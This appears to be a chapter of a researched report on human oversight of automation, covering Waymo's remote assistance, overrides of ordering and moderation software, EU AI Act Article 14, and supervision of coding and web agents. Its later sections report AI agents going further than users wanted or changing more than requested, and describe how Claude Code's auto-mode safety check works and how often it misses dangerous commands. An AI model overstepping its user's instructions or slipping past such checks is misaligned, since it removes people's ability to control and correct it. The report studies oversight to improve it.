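A fast answer can still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers approached a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so the law required traffic to stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what followed.

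The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Nobody crashed, and the investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, and his report argues that this case casts doubt on the claim. The case does show a limit to it, because a vehicle can check advice against what it detects but asks for help mainly when that information isn't enough. In Waymo's cyclist example, the car could reject a path because its sensors had detected someone about to enter it. In Austin, the car asked for help because its software was unsure what the bus was doing, so it had little basis for rejecting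 the answer.

In his report, Markey also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given her an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. She was working in Michigan, and the bus was still displaying its signals when the car moved off, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them too. She may have misread the scene or the question. *When Stopping Fails* says that companies need to formalize guidance so that vehicles can interpret it without ambiguity. The questions people receive need to be unambiguous too. A "No" to the question in Austin could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

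A company could require a second agent's agreement before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. This would lengthen the queue, but a car that has stopped for children can wait longer than one blocking a junction.

The incident was one of several in Austin. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an evaluation in October 2025, and in December Waymo reported a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The safety board has since looked into another case, from 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The public record doesn't show whether an agent gave advice in the others.

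Remote agents also help after an incident. When a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### When no vehicle asks for help

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

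The regulator's public statements, as reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), don't mention remote agents, so it is unclear whether the cars requested help, received bad advice or never sent a request. If they never sent one, that would expose a weakness of relying on the car to start every exchange. Software that misclassifies a closed lane as open with high confidence won't send a request, and no agent is watching who could correct it. Adding agents would shorten the queue but would not prevent this kind of mistake.

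Constant monitoring would bring back the vigilance problem and reduce the number of vehicles each person could help. A company could instead have its system call an agent whenever a car enters an area with reported roadworks, whether or not the driving software is uncertain. This would catch some mistakes the software makes when it is confident, but it would also produce many unnecessary requests.

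Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. That record covers vehicles and remote agents working together, so we can't tell from it how well the cars would drive alone. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who calls the service "highly automated" but says it has "a lot of human components behind the scenes".

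### Missing request rates and uneven rules

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles receive remote help. Waymo called the information a trade secret and argued that the number of requests would mean little because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to counting every request, but Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan, which Markey had requested.

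Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, a share that has since fallen to about 6%. This suggests that its cars now handle such obstacles better, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen but gives no numbers.

Nobody outside the companies can judge staffing without knowing how often vehicles need help. One agent for every 43 vehicles could be ample if each vehicle needs an answer once a day, and far too few if each needs one every ten minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo also declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles at a city hearing in March 2026. Waymo had published the worldwide totals two weeks earlier, but they don't show how many agents could help San Francisco's cars on a particular evening.

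Markey's report also found that practices vary widely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them on US road rules and gives the most complex work to staff in the United States. In 2025, it also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance against an industry guideline. The report treats the longer communication delay to the Philippines as a serious risk, but the companies say agents don't help avoid collisions, so knowledge of local roads is probably the more important concern.

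On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill to set standards for remote operators' work locations, qualifications and connection delay, and to require companies to report on their operations. The announcement mentions neither a minimum number of operators nor a limit on how long a vehicle may wait for an answer. In San Francisco, cars waited because agents were busy, so a 300-millisecond standard for connection delay would not have helped.

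California already has training requirements for remote operators, which Zoox says it meets, and a law on how driverless vehicles must respond to emergency services. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of waiting times, said after the power cut that remote operation needs regulation.

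Waymo has grown since it published its staffing figure. It provided more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and more than half a million in November. A recall in June covered nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), though the number in service may differ. If 70 agents still covered 3,800 vehicles, each agent would have 54. At 30 seconds per request, they could handle 2.2 requests per vehicle per hour, down from 2.8. Waymo expects better software to keep reducing the requests per mile. If it does, a larger fleet may need no more agents on an ordinary day, but more cars could request help at once in the next power cut.

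## Overriding single decisions on ordering and moderation platforms

Ordering and moderation software makes separate decisions, such as buying nine cases of water or removing one video, and a person can often change one without stopping the rest. Herrmann extends his six levels of intervention to such decisions. The person can reject or edit a decision, change the rule behind a group of decisions, or pause the flow until something has changed. Handling decisions one at a time gives finer control than changing a rule that covers thousands.

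### One stock order from forecast to delivery

Suppose a shop's software forecasts sales of 40 bottles of water a day. It aims to have three days' sales in stock plus a reserve of 30 bottles, and the shop has 50. It therefore needs 3 × 40 + 30 − 50 = 100 bottles. Water comes in cases of 12, so the software orders nine cases. The manager can step in at several points:

| Stage | What normally happens | What the manager can do |
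|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The software predicts 40 bottles a day | Raise the forecast to 60 because of a street festival |
| Quantity | The software calculates nine cases | Change the number of cases, or reject the order |
| Supplier and transport | The software books both | Pause the order until a storm has passed |
| Dispatch | The supplier sends the lorry | Refuse or return the delivery |

She could also change a rule, for instance by raising the reserve for every drink during a heatwave.

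If the manager changed the forecast to 60, the software would order 14 cases. She could get the same delivery by changing the order from nine cases to 14, but the two overrides affect later orders differently. An edit to the order applies only once, and if the five extra cases don't sell, the software counts them as stock and orders less next time. A changed forecast or reserve continues to affect later orders until it expires or somebody restores the old value, so she can forget to restore it, just as a truck driver can forget to switch the brake assistant back on.

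Herrmann wants a person to be able to review an automated order before anything else happens to it. But a manager who spent 20 seconds on each of 500 daily orders would need almost three hours, so she would have to choose which ones to check.

The Chinese retailer JD.com tracks an "automation rate" for its orders. *ORPR* (2025), which describes a new ordering model, defines this rate as the share of the model's decisions that the company adopts for execution. A high rate may mean that the orders are good or that nobody checks them. When JD.com tested the model for 30 days in September 2025, its managers favoured products with high automation rates so that human changes would affect the comparison less. The test therefore provides little evidence about the products that staff override most.

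### What managers know that the software does not

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar and colleagues examined orders for 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. Store managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. They seemed to consider the cost of handling goods inside the store and the extra sales that fuller shelves might bring, both of which the ordering system ignored.

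These managers were partly pursuing a different goal from the software's, so judging their overrides only by the software's own costs could have made good ones look like mistakes. Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. But the researchers observed existing behaviour rather than running an experiment, so they had to infer the managers' reasons from patterns in the orders.

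### Two experiments with opposite results

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) measured the effect of overrides on profit in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. They worked with a car parts retailer whose software recommended removing certain products from certain stores. The retailer's merchants could overrule these recommendations. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants in the rest.

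The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They helped with products whose sales were still growing, and did harm with mature and declining ones.

The same researchers and Dayton Steele found the opposite average result in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. Here the merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the sales forecast that an algorithm then used to make the stocking decision. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with automation alone.

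This experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The fifth of products that had earned the most in the previous year accounted for 97% of the net gain. For products between the 20th and 40th percentiles, overrides lowered profits. Among established products, the merchants changed the forecast for 82% of those in the more profitable half and 79% of those in the less profitable half, where Kesavan and colleagues found no significant gain.

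Overrides helped with growing products in both experiments. Such products have a short sales history, so the software has less data to work with. The experiments give weaker support for having people adjust the forecast and leave the final decision to the algorithm. That division is plausible, since the merchant contributes what she knows about demand and the algorithm still does the arithmetic. But neither experiment compared adjusting forecasts with overriding final decisions on the same products, and the earlier one covered only products that the software proposed to remove.

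### When an adjustment improves a forecast

Changing a forecast improves it only if the change goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the error. If the software forecasts 110 sales and actual sales are 100, cutting the forecast by 10 removes the error. Cutting it by 25 leaves an error of 15 in the other direction, which is larger than the original error of 10.

Kesavan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to many forecasts at once. Let ε be the software's error on a product, meaning its forecast minus true demand, and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the remaining error is

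var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The covariance cov(ε, η) is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Adjusting reduces the variance of the error only if this covariance is below −½ var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was about 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181. It was −2,065, and the adjustments reduced the variance of the error by about 1,768. A merchant with useful private knowledge can still fail to reduce the variance if she also makes many changes on a hunch.

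Gains in profit did not always match gains in accuracy. Overrides added more profit for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although accuracy gains did not differ significantly between the two.

### Which orders deserve a person's attention

The German university KLU summarizes a study of 30 million forecasts in *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*. Planners at a large European grocer adjusted only about 5% of the AI system's forecasts, and only half of their changes improved the forecast. They often overcompensated for the weather or a discount that the software had already included. When they had information that the software lacked, such as news of a local event or a competitor's plans, their chance of improving the forecast rose to more than 70%.

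Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, found that planners' large increases to forecasts were common but often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. The planners chose which forecasts to change, so these results don't show how accurate their changes to the other 95% would have been.

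Researchers disagree about whether people help more when demand is uncertain. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on data from a large retailer, finds that managers can improve forecasts when past data are limited or uncertainty is high. In *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) report that people in a retail field experiment helped most when uncertainty was low and the forecast horizon was long, and least when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short. The two studies may cover different kinds of uncertainty. A manager can know more than the software about a new product, but neither can predict random daily swings in sales.

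Some companies remove the override. *AI vs. human buyers* describes a system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which the algorithm's orders are final. The system ran out of stock less often and held less inventory than human buyers, who could ignore the algorithm's recommendations. According to Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers*, algorithms took over all the slow-moving products, which cut the number of products that people managed by 70% and let buyers concentrate on the top sellers. This division is consistent with the spare-parts experiment, where the useful overrides were mostly on the products that earned the most.

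A small shop with simple software may need overrides more widely. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that introduced recommendations based on a moving average of past sales in some of its shops. Service levels improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day. The managers still ordered popular items early when they expected demand to rise, and postponed recommended orders for slow sellers. The study compared shops with and without the system, so the 2.9% combines the effects of the recommendations and the overrides.

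### A little control makes people accept a forecast

Overrides can also affect whether people use the software at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three experiments in which people predicted how real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and earned more money for better predictions. They could use a statistical model, but the researchers told them that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

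In the first two experiments, participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own before they started. The researchers varied how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose them:

| Experiment | Permitted changes | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 288 people in a laboratory | None | 32% |
| 1 | Up to 10 points on every forecast | 76% |
| 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
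| 2: 816 people online | None | 47% |
| 2 | Up to 10 points | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 5 points | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 2 points | 68% |

Being allowed to change the forecast made a large difference, but the size of the permitted change had almost no effect. People also changed forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those with a limit of two points moved them by 1.33 points on average.

The people who could adjust the model's forecasts earned more because that option kept more of them from rejecting a model that predicted better than they did. Their adjustments did little to improve it. In the third experiment, people who relied on their own judgment missed by 24.5 points on average, and the model alone missed by 18.2. If 47% of people use the model, a rough estimate of the average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5 points. If 68% use it, the average falls to 20.2, even if no one's adjustments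 improve the forecasts.

Giving people more freedom to adjust the model made their forecasts worse. In the second round of the third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 points missed by 17.9 points, about the same as the model alone. Those who chose to adjust it without limit missed by 20.3. Although people chose these methods themselves, they had been randomly assigned to be offered either the limited or the unlimited version, and the group offered the limited version did better.

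Being able to adjust the forecasts also made people more willing to use the model unaltered later. After a first round in which they could change the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to make changes. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar effect when the forecasts came from another person rather than a model. The option to adjust those forecasts by up to five points raised acceptance from 21% to 41%.

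A two-point adjustment was enough to make people accept the model, but it could not correct a 40-point error. The participants were students and online workers who knew nothing about the pupils that the model didn't. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people might not accept a far less accurate model even if they could adjust it. They also acknowledge that a tight limit may do harm when people have important information that the model lacks, as a shop manager does before a street festival. Professionals may also react strongly to a machine's mistakes. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer, and finds that managers make larger adjustments when an AI system performs poorly.

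### Content moderation and the right to appeal

A shop manager can change an order before the lorry leaves, but on a large social media platform the software usually acts first and a person reviews the decision only later, often because the user has complained. *Trading nuance for scale?* examined 439 million moderation decisions on eight very large platforms in Europe and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically.

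TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok says it later confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions as accurate.

If both percentages apply to all 112 million items, about 105 million removals were automatic and 2.5 million of those were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day. This estimate depends on how TikTok confirms a decision. If it counts every removal that nobody successfully challenged as correct, the estimate leaves out wrong removals that users gave up challenging.

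TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last three months of 2025, 152.6 million of them by automation, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstated videos equal 4.8% of the removals, but this isn't the automation's error rate, because people made some of the removals and some mistakes were probably never reviewed.

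The totals are also hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025, a quarter of the number for the second half. But the second-half total includes advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments. None of these figures measures how much harmful content the software left online, so a platform could improve its accuracy rate by removing only the most obvious cases.

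Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users can challenge a moderation decision through the platform itself. The European Commission counts 165 million appealed decisions across the EU since the law began to apply. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million.

The share of appeals that succeed, here 30%, can be higher than the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. Thirty of the wrongly treated users appeal, along with 70 users whose posts did break the rules. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, it reverses 30% of the appealed removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong. The other 20 mistakes stand because nobody appealed them.

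The independent bodies that users can turn to next reverse decisions even more often. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, but they had reviewed only about 1,800 cases. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled against platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that the centre ruled in favour of some users only because the platform had not sent it the content.

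A low number of appeals can also mean that appealing is difficult. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary view that Meta does not give users a proper way to challenge its decisions. According to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), platforms published their first reports in a common EU format in early 2026, which should make their figures easier to compare.

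An appeal gives the person affected by a decision a fine-grained form of control. A successful appeal corrects one removal, but the software can repeat the mistake unless the platform also changes the rule or retrains the classifier.

### Why employees need their organisation's backing

A "reject" button is of little use to an employee who expects trouble for pressing it. In Herrmann's example of the pump warning, if an employee refuses to replace the pump and it fails, everyone can see who made the decision, but nobody is likely to find out if she replaces a pump that would have lasted another year. She therefore has good reason to agree with the software even when she thinks it is wrong.

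Herrmann therefore argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects or even encourages such decisions. Managers should specify who may intervene and under what conditions, and colleagues and supervisors should recognise it when someone does. People outside the team may also need to know. If a householder overrides a burglar alarm, for example, the security service must be able to verify that the override came from her. He also suggests that employees decide what they would do before looking at the software's proposal, so that they notice disagreements more easily.

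He supports this with argument and examples but has not measured how backing changes the number or quality of overrides. Encouragement alone could make results worse, since the car-parts merchants were allowed to overrule their software and lost money by doing so. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* also finds that overrides can do harm when managers are under pressure from stakeholders or have the wrong incentives. An organisation can find out which overrides to encourage by following the software in a small random share of cases and comparing the results, as the car-parts retailer did.

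### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some organisations to make overrides possible. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, and says that providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
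- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

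These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will begin on 2 August 2028.

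Restocking a shop and ordinary content moderation are not on the list, so Article 14 would not apply to most of the systems described above. It would apply to software that selects job applicants or checks benefit claims. For such software, it requires a way to reject a decision and to stop the system, but does not explicitly require a way to change the rule behind a batch of decisions.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is close to the backing Herrmann asks for, though an inspector may find it easier to check a training certificate than to find out what happens to a clerk who keeps rejecting the software's recommendations.

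## Supervising AI agents by approving steps, approving plans or interrupting

A clerk who checks benefit claims usually reviews one finished recommendation at a time. An AI agent working on a user's computer may take dozens of small actions to complete a request, each building on the ones before. The user can approve each action, approve a plan for all of them, or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

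### One coding task at three sizes of oversight

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the error that makes an online shop charge the wrong sales tax. The agent reads 12 files, edits 6, runs the shop's tests 10 times, installs a software package and uploads the result to the team's shared code. Of these 30 actions, the 12 file reads usually need no approval, but if each of the others does, the developer answers 18 permission prompts.

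| Arrangement | Decisions if all goes well | What she judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 18 | One edit or command at a time | She may stop reading the prompts |
| Approve the plan | 1 | The intended steps, before any of them happen | The plan may leave out a risky detail |
| Let it run and interrupt | 0 | The work in progress | She has to be watching, and some actions can't be undone |

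Approving each action also makes the agent wait. If the user goes to lunch while a prompt is waiting, the agent does nothing until she returns. The prompt may also not tell her enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, it showed the command that starts a script but not what the script would do to the user's files.

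*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines all three arrangements. The agent drafts a plan, which the user can edit, and starts only when the user accepts it. If it needs a new plan halfway through, it asks the user to accept that one too. The user can pause it at any time. It asks for approval of single actions only when they may be hard to undo. It never asks before scrolling a page and always asks before uploading a file. A language model judges each click, because clicking a button might open a menu or buy a plane ticket.

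### When the user takes over the browser

Users of Magentic-UI can also operate the agent's browser themselves. The agent may ask them to do this, for example to complete a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, asked users to take over when a site needed a password or payment details.

When a user takes over from an agent, for example to enter a password, this is the finest-grained form of traded control, because the person does the clicking and typing. The reason for taking over is different from the reason in a car. The agent could type the password, but the user may not want it to have one, so better agents won't remove the need for this kind of takeover.

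In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent they could pause, overrule and resume. Some took over to handle CAPTCHAs and awkward menus, and some stopped the agent before a step they couldn't reverse. Many stepped in because the agent had made a mistake or got stuck. Others realised what they wanted only when they saw the agent doing something else. For example, a person who asks for toothpaste may not think to name a brand until the agent has put the wrong one in the basket.

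People also differed in when and how often they stepped in, and in what they did afterwards. One group intervened early and briefly, then gave control back. Another stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task by hand. A third alternated with the agent throughout, and a fourth hardly intervened at all. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would intervene. People rated agents that used these predictions 36.8% more useful.

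### How few human steps can be enough

In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) measured how much a little human help adds. Their agent highlights its next action in the browser and carries it out within five seconds unless the user objects, which is level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They tested it on 27 web tasks with a strong and a weak language model.

| Who did the tasks | Success | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
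|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person took only 15.2% of the steps, and success roughly doubled. The person took almost half the steps with the weaker model, and the pair did worse than a person working alone, so an agent that needs too much correction can reduce accuracy as well as add work.

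Three of the researchers acted as the users. They knew the tool and watched closely, so the results show what attentive people can achieve. The lead of six percentage points over a person working alone amounts to fewer than two tasks out of 27. The models are now old, and a current agent would fail less often by itself.

Guo and colleagues' participants, who were not the developers, also did a small part of the work. On average they took 1.6 of 8.7 steps in tasks the researchers set and 0.9 of 7.0 in tasks they chose. The totals for the whole dataset, 1,476 human and 2,748 agent actions, imply a larger human share of about 35%, and Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

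Who starts the intervention also matters. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, letting people take over whenever they liked raised one model's success rate on a harder set of tasks from 6.7% to 66.7% and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. When the agent had to ask for help, the gains were small because it rarely asked. An agent may not recognise that it needs help, like a driverless car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

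Agents that ask at the right moments can be pleasant to work with. In *Human Tool* (2026), an agent that called on the user at key decision points scored 70.9 out of 100 for usability in one kind of task and 79.8 in another, against 58.2 and 60.2 for a comparison system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way instead of only at the end. Both findings reflect how users felt about working with the agents, not how well the work turned out.

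### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People in these experiments were there to supervise, whereas Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at what people do in ordinary work. The AI company analysed use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still prompted users to approve each action by default.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action.

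This reading is plausible, but the two trends don't establish it. A new user who dislikes a command can reject it at the prompt, while someone with automatic approval has to interrupt the agent, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. The figures also don't show that the interruptions happened in the automatically approved sessions. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more input. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses how small the increase is and concludes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

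The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic's own employees showed the opposite trend. Their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success on their hardest tasks doubled.

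Long turns are also harder to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than most people can keep watching a display where little happens. Nobody measured how many mistakes went unnoticed.

People seem to interrupt agents mostly to steer them. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

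Claude Code also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did better than the agents in ProSoftArena, though Anthropic concedes that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people who approve every action catch the dangerous ones. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. In each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful could run, even if the tester approved it.

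The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most prompts, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the other two figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
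| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A company that ran a command only if it passed both checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. On these figures, human review adds almost nothing to the automated check. But the testers had to answer every prompt. Someone who saw only the few doubtful ones might read them more carefully, which the study didn't test.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation and fits older research on vigilance, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

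Anthropic was testing its own product, and it announced the results together with its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or customers of their own to lose. A developer whose company's database is at stake may read prompts more closely. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The August article also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands, which is needed to interpret the 89% because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

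These objections can't easily explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, and independent evidence supports the low human figure. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among less careful reviewers was not significantly different, at 67%. A command that deletes data may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code can't make up for approving actions without checking them. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents differently.

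In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the study, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking the user for approval. But he notes that the check still let through 11% of the planted commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to anything they could seriously damage.

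Anthropic offers a second comparison from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions may not represent the rest.

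### Rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of prompts

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

A rejection rate doesn't measure accuracy, however. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A user who rejects only those ten has a rejection rate of 1% and makes no mistakes. Another who rejects 30 at random has a rate of 3% and will probably stop none of the dangerous ones. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach, and a plan contains far more to disagree with than a command to run the tests.

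The planted commands are better evidence because Anthropic knew the right answer. It planted none in plans, so its figures don't show whether approving a plan catches more danger than approving single steps. Plan approval does suit the problems that developers in Wu and colleagues' study complained about most. If an agent has misunderstood the task or intends to change too much, its plan may show this before it changes anything.

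### How auto mode returns control to the person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the automated check. It works in these steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later.
2. A fast check looks at everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, and it blocks when in doubt.
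3. A slower check reconsiders whatever the fast one flagged.
4. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

In an early evaluation, the fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. Adding the slower check reduced the rate of wrong blocks to 0.4%. Together, the two checks missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

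Of the two limits in the last step, the session limit matters mainly in very long sessions, because at a false-block rate of 0.4% an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 blocks. An agent may try several versions of the same step, so false blocks aren't independent, and three in a row are more likely than the one in about 16 million tries that independence would imply. Such a run usually means that the agent can't find an acceptable way forward, which makes it a reasonable time to call a person.

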